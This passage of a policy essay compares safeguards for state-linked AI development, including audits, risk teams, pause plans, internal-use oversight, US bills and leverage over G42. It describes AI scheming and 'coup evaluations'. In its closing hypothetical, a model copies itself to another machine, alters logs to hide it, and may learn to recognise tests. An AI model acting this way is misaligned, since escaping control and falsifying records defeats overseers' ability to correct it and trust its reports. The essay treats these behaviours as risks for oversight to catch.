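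### Auditors and a separate risk team

The internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked, and try to show how the project's safety methods could fail. Existing inspectors general can demand documents and hear from whistleblowers, but they lack the technical knowledge. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests appointing a special one, as Congress did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports findings to Congress twice a year, and the public should see them within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security. But the president can dismiss inspectors general.

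The risk team would only estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, and others would decide whether to accept it. Someone who does both jobs may be tempted to skew the estimate to fit the decision. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council recommended keeping the two tasks distinct but did not recommend separate staff, because they might not talk to each other enough. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify a separate team, and proposes that it meet the safety staff regularly.

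Nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a probability, and experts' estimates differ widely. A rough estimate could still be useful if the same team made it the same way each time. If the figure rose from 1 per cent in March to 5 per cent in June, the board would at least know to ask what had caused the increase.

Hiring analysts who tell leaders things they'd rather not hear is probably the easiest safeguard for G42 to adopt. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, a job that already depends on such analysts. He would give up no formal power by hiring a few more, though he could also ignore them.

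### The cost of delay

The main objection to these safeguards is that they would slow the project down while its rivals carried on. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that they would slow it down. She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. She wants its leaders to prepare for that.

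Her three remaining features partly address the second half. The first is an intelligence division, separate from the people building the AI, which would measure how far ahead or behind rivals were. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later thought that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. The division would also write detailed plans for a pause and for responding to a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, a theft of model weights or an attempted coup from inside the project. If the pause were long, the United States would tell China about it, offer evidence of the danger and propose a treaty.

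The second safeguard is a project at an Energy Department laboratory to develop ways to check that the other side had stopped. One idea is a chip that blocks prohibited computations. The staff would need less secrecy than the people building the models, so they could work with other countries. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions in 1988, while their governments were still rivals.

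The third safeguard is a plan for automated research that limits how much AI may speed up the project. If AI made research 30 times faster, human reviewers might have to do at least 30 times as much checking, so a review team of 100 would have to grow to 3,000 people or let most of the work through unread.

These replies work best if the rival also wants to stop. If it doesn't, the leaders will be tempted to skip the safeguards that delay work by months, and may keep only those that cause little delay, such as the one-hour halt and the separate risk estimate.

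### Models for internal use only

Stix and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, focus on models that a developer uses itself and may never release. Their recommendations are for private companies, but an intelligence agency's model could easily stay internal for good. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that this is risky because outsiders never see an internal model's faults, whereas people complain about a public product's faults and the company often fixes them.

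Stix and colleagues propose two groups. A team of employees would test each model before anyone used it, especially for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. The team would also restrict access to the model and write a report. A more independent board would then decide whether staff could use the model. If the board agreed, it would write a policy stating who could use the model and for what, and would later review the records of use. Stix and colleagues also propose "coup evaluations", which would measure whether a model could and would help someone seize power.

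A usage policy for internal models would fill the gap in G42's framework. If an Emirati agency wanted G42 staff to run an unreleased hacking model for it, someone would have to write down the agency's name, the purpose and the limits. That record would be useful even if nobody dared to refuse the request.

Other parts of the proposal would work badly at a developer controlled by a security establishment. Stix and colleagues suggest that government officials could staff the board once models became a national security concern. At a private company this adds an outside check, but at G42 it could fill the board with Tahnoon's subordinates. The proposal also involves sharing test results and emergency plans with government agencies while giving the public only an outline of how the oversight worked. That assumes the agencies are separate from the developer.

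### Inspectors, legislators and other states

Members of Congress have recently proposed much stronger outside checks, although they wrote them for companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or customers used them. It would also let the commerce secretary block a model and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. The FRONTIER Act relies on outside verifiers, and its July version required companies' safety frameworks to cover internal use (Office of Representative Trahan, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). Another bill would let federal evaluators ask how much development work AI had completed without human review, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides.

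None of these is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

"No industry gets to police itself," said Sara Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office. The same could be said of governments. If the Pentagon ran the developer, Commerce Department inspectors would work for the same president as the people they inspected. Inspectors who answered to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office's, would be harder for the president to call off.

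The Trump administration has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of its "Super Intelligence Force", which oversees private developers (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force has told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

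Clayton doesn't run any of these companies, so his position is different from Tahnoon's. But the arrangement worries people who want civilian oversight. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a review staffed by the intelligence community and influenced by industry would be no better than relying on chief executives. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any government restriction on a model, and perhaps wants Congress to be able to override it.

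Court review works naturally when the government blocks a model, because the company has a reason to sue. In a secret government project, the danger is that nobody blocks the model, and the people it might harm don't know it exists. A law would therefore have to let someone inside the project, such as the safety board, go to court.

Each additional inspector is another person a spy could recruit. The nuclear board's staff have handled classified material for decades, which suggests the risk is manageable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Pentagon's security manual for sensitive intelligence and the "Five Safes", a set of rules for letting researchers use confidential data. Under rules like these, an inspector reads the files in a secure room and can take notes out only after someone checks them. The checker could remove an embarrassing finding, so a legislator or judge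 with a security clearance should get the unedited notes.

States could also warn each other. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites two precedents. Governments agreed a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in 1986, after Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. The convention covers military reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. The organisation can also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources. Under a similar rule for AI, a foreign laboratory's discovery could prompt an official question to Abu Dhabi.

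The table lists what each safeguard would require and whether it could exist at a developer whose chair is also the national security adviser.

| Safeguard | Who gives up power? | Does it need an independent court or legislature? | Could it exist under such a chair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reports and urgent warnings | Managers who now decide what their superiors hear | Only to make the chair share them | Yes, as far as the chair |
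| Dissent panel | Managers who could otherwise ignore an engineer | To protect staff who challenge the top | Yes, for disputes below the chair |
| Pauses by staff | Managers, for a few hours | No, if the pause is short | Yes, until he orders a restart |
| Binding board | The chair or president | Yes | Only as a promise he can withdraw |
| Internal audit | Managers, and leaders if the findings go outside | Yes, to audit the leaders | Yes, for everyone below him |
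| Separate risk team | The builders, who no longer estimate their own risk | No | Yes |
| Internal usage policy | Staff and agencies that want the model | To bind the security agencies | Yes, for staff; doubtful for agencies |
| Cleared outside inspectors | The developer and the agencies that keep its secrets | Yes, or a foreign government with leverage | Only if someone he needs insists |
| Reporting between states | The government | No, but other states must be able to respond | Yes, if he supports it |

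### What outsiders can withhold

Where no court or legislature can overrule the chair, outsiders can influence him only through what he wants from them. In G42's case, that is investment, chips and customers.

Minority shareholders often negotiate a list of decisions that need their consent, such as selling the company or taking on large debts. Microsoft, or the American investors with whom G42 has discussed selling shares, could ask to add to that list the release or internal use of any model that crosses a danger threshold. If the contract sent disputes to arbitrators in London, the investors would have something close to an independent court. There is no public sign that Microsoft has such a right. Even if it did, the arbitrators could probably award it money but couldn't make an Emirati intelligence service stop using a model. The best time to ask is before investing, because an investor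 who threatens to leave afterwards may have to sell at a loss.

Chip exports offer more leverage, since G42 has already given up its Chinese equipment to keep access to American technology. If it has to reapply in April 2027 for permission to receive advanced chips, American officials could require incident reports or visits by evaluators as a condition of approval. Abu Dhabi would probably accept an evaluator from METR more easily than one from an American spy agency.

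This leverage is limited because the chips G42 already has will keep working, and because the United States, which granted access partly to keep the company away from China, would hesitate to push it back toward China. The leverage also depends on officials knowing where the chips are. In early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

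The United States can also cut off access to its models, as it did to all foreign nationals with Fable 5. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) criticizes the process and transparency of that decision. If foreign partners can't tell what would make Washington cut them off, they don't know what to fix and have more reason to look for another supplier.

Foreign customers can ask for test results and buy elsewhere if they don't get them. A hospital or bank could reasonably demand an outside audit of the product it uses. But such a customer has little influence over a model that G42 builds for the Emirati state, and might not know the model exists.

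Open weights give outsiders evidence about a developer's safety work but no control over the developer. If researchers found that a published Falcon or K2 model had a dangerous ability its developer had missed, investors and customers could ask what else the developer had missed. But open weights also weaken an embargo, because a developer that loses access to American products can download another developer's open model and build on it.

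### Two weeks before the deadline

Suppose the US project exists, with all of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards, and the president has promised to unveil a new model on 4 July. The model will manage computer networks across the federal government. On 20 June, with a few days of training left, an engineer runs 200 tests of whether the model tries to escape its controls. In three of them, the model copies itself to another machine and alters the log to hide the copying.

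The warning could fail at the outset if her manager says that the test software is faulty and asks her to spend a week repeating everything before she alarms anyone. If she calls the duty officer instead, training stops that morning, and by lunchtime the auditors and the risk team have her explanation. The risk team points out that 3 failures in 200 is 1.5 per cent and agencies would run the model about 10,000 times a day. At that rate it would try to escape about 150 times a day, although real tasks may prompt fewer attempts than the tests did.

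The emergency message reaches the board and the president that afternoon. Both should get it at the same moment, because the warning might stop with the president's staff if they could withhold it from the board.

The danger can remain even if the president never orders anyone to ignore it. He can ask the engineers to fix it by the end of the month. They train the model not to copy itself, run the 200 tests again and get no failures, and his advisers say the problem is solved. But by the formula for the upper limit on risk after a clean record, 200 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, the rate they started with. The model might also have learned to recognise the tests. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches of this kind can teach a model to hide bad behaviour.

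On 30 June the board votes on whether agencies may use the model. Three of the five members accept the fix, one short of the four votes the model needs. The president can still try to persuade one of the other two. He can also declare that protecting government networks is a strategic matter outside the board's authority, or call the launch a demonstration. The board could go to court if Congress had given it that right, but it would have only four days, and judges often defer to the president on national security. The auditors could alert the congressional committees, which couldn't pass a law by 4 July but could make the launch embarrassing. The president might well unveil an older model instead.

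If the same case arose in Abu Dhabi, the deadline would be the UAE's national day on 2 December, and the chairman, Tahnoon, would be the head of state's brother. With the same internal rules, the engineer could still stop the training, and the risk team could calculate that the new tests prove very little. Their report would reach Tahnoon within hours, perhaps faster than in Washington. If he wanted to launch anyway, no board could refuse him and no legislature could hold a hearing. Microsoft's Brad Smith could object if somebody told him in time, but American officials watching G42's chips would notice nothing unusual.

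But Tahnoon could also privately ask the president for another month, which no engineer could do. If he did, the public would probably hear only that the launch had moved to January.
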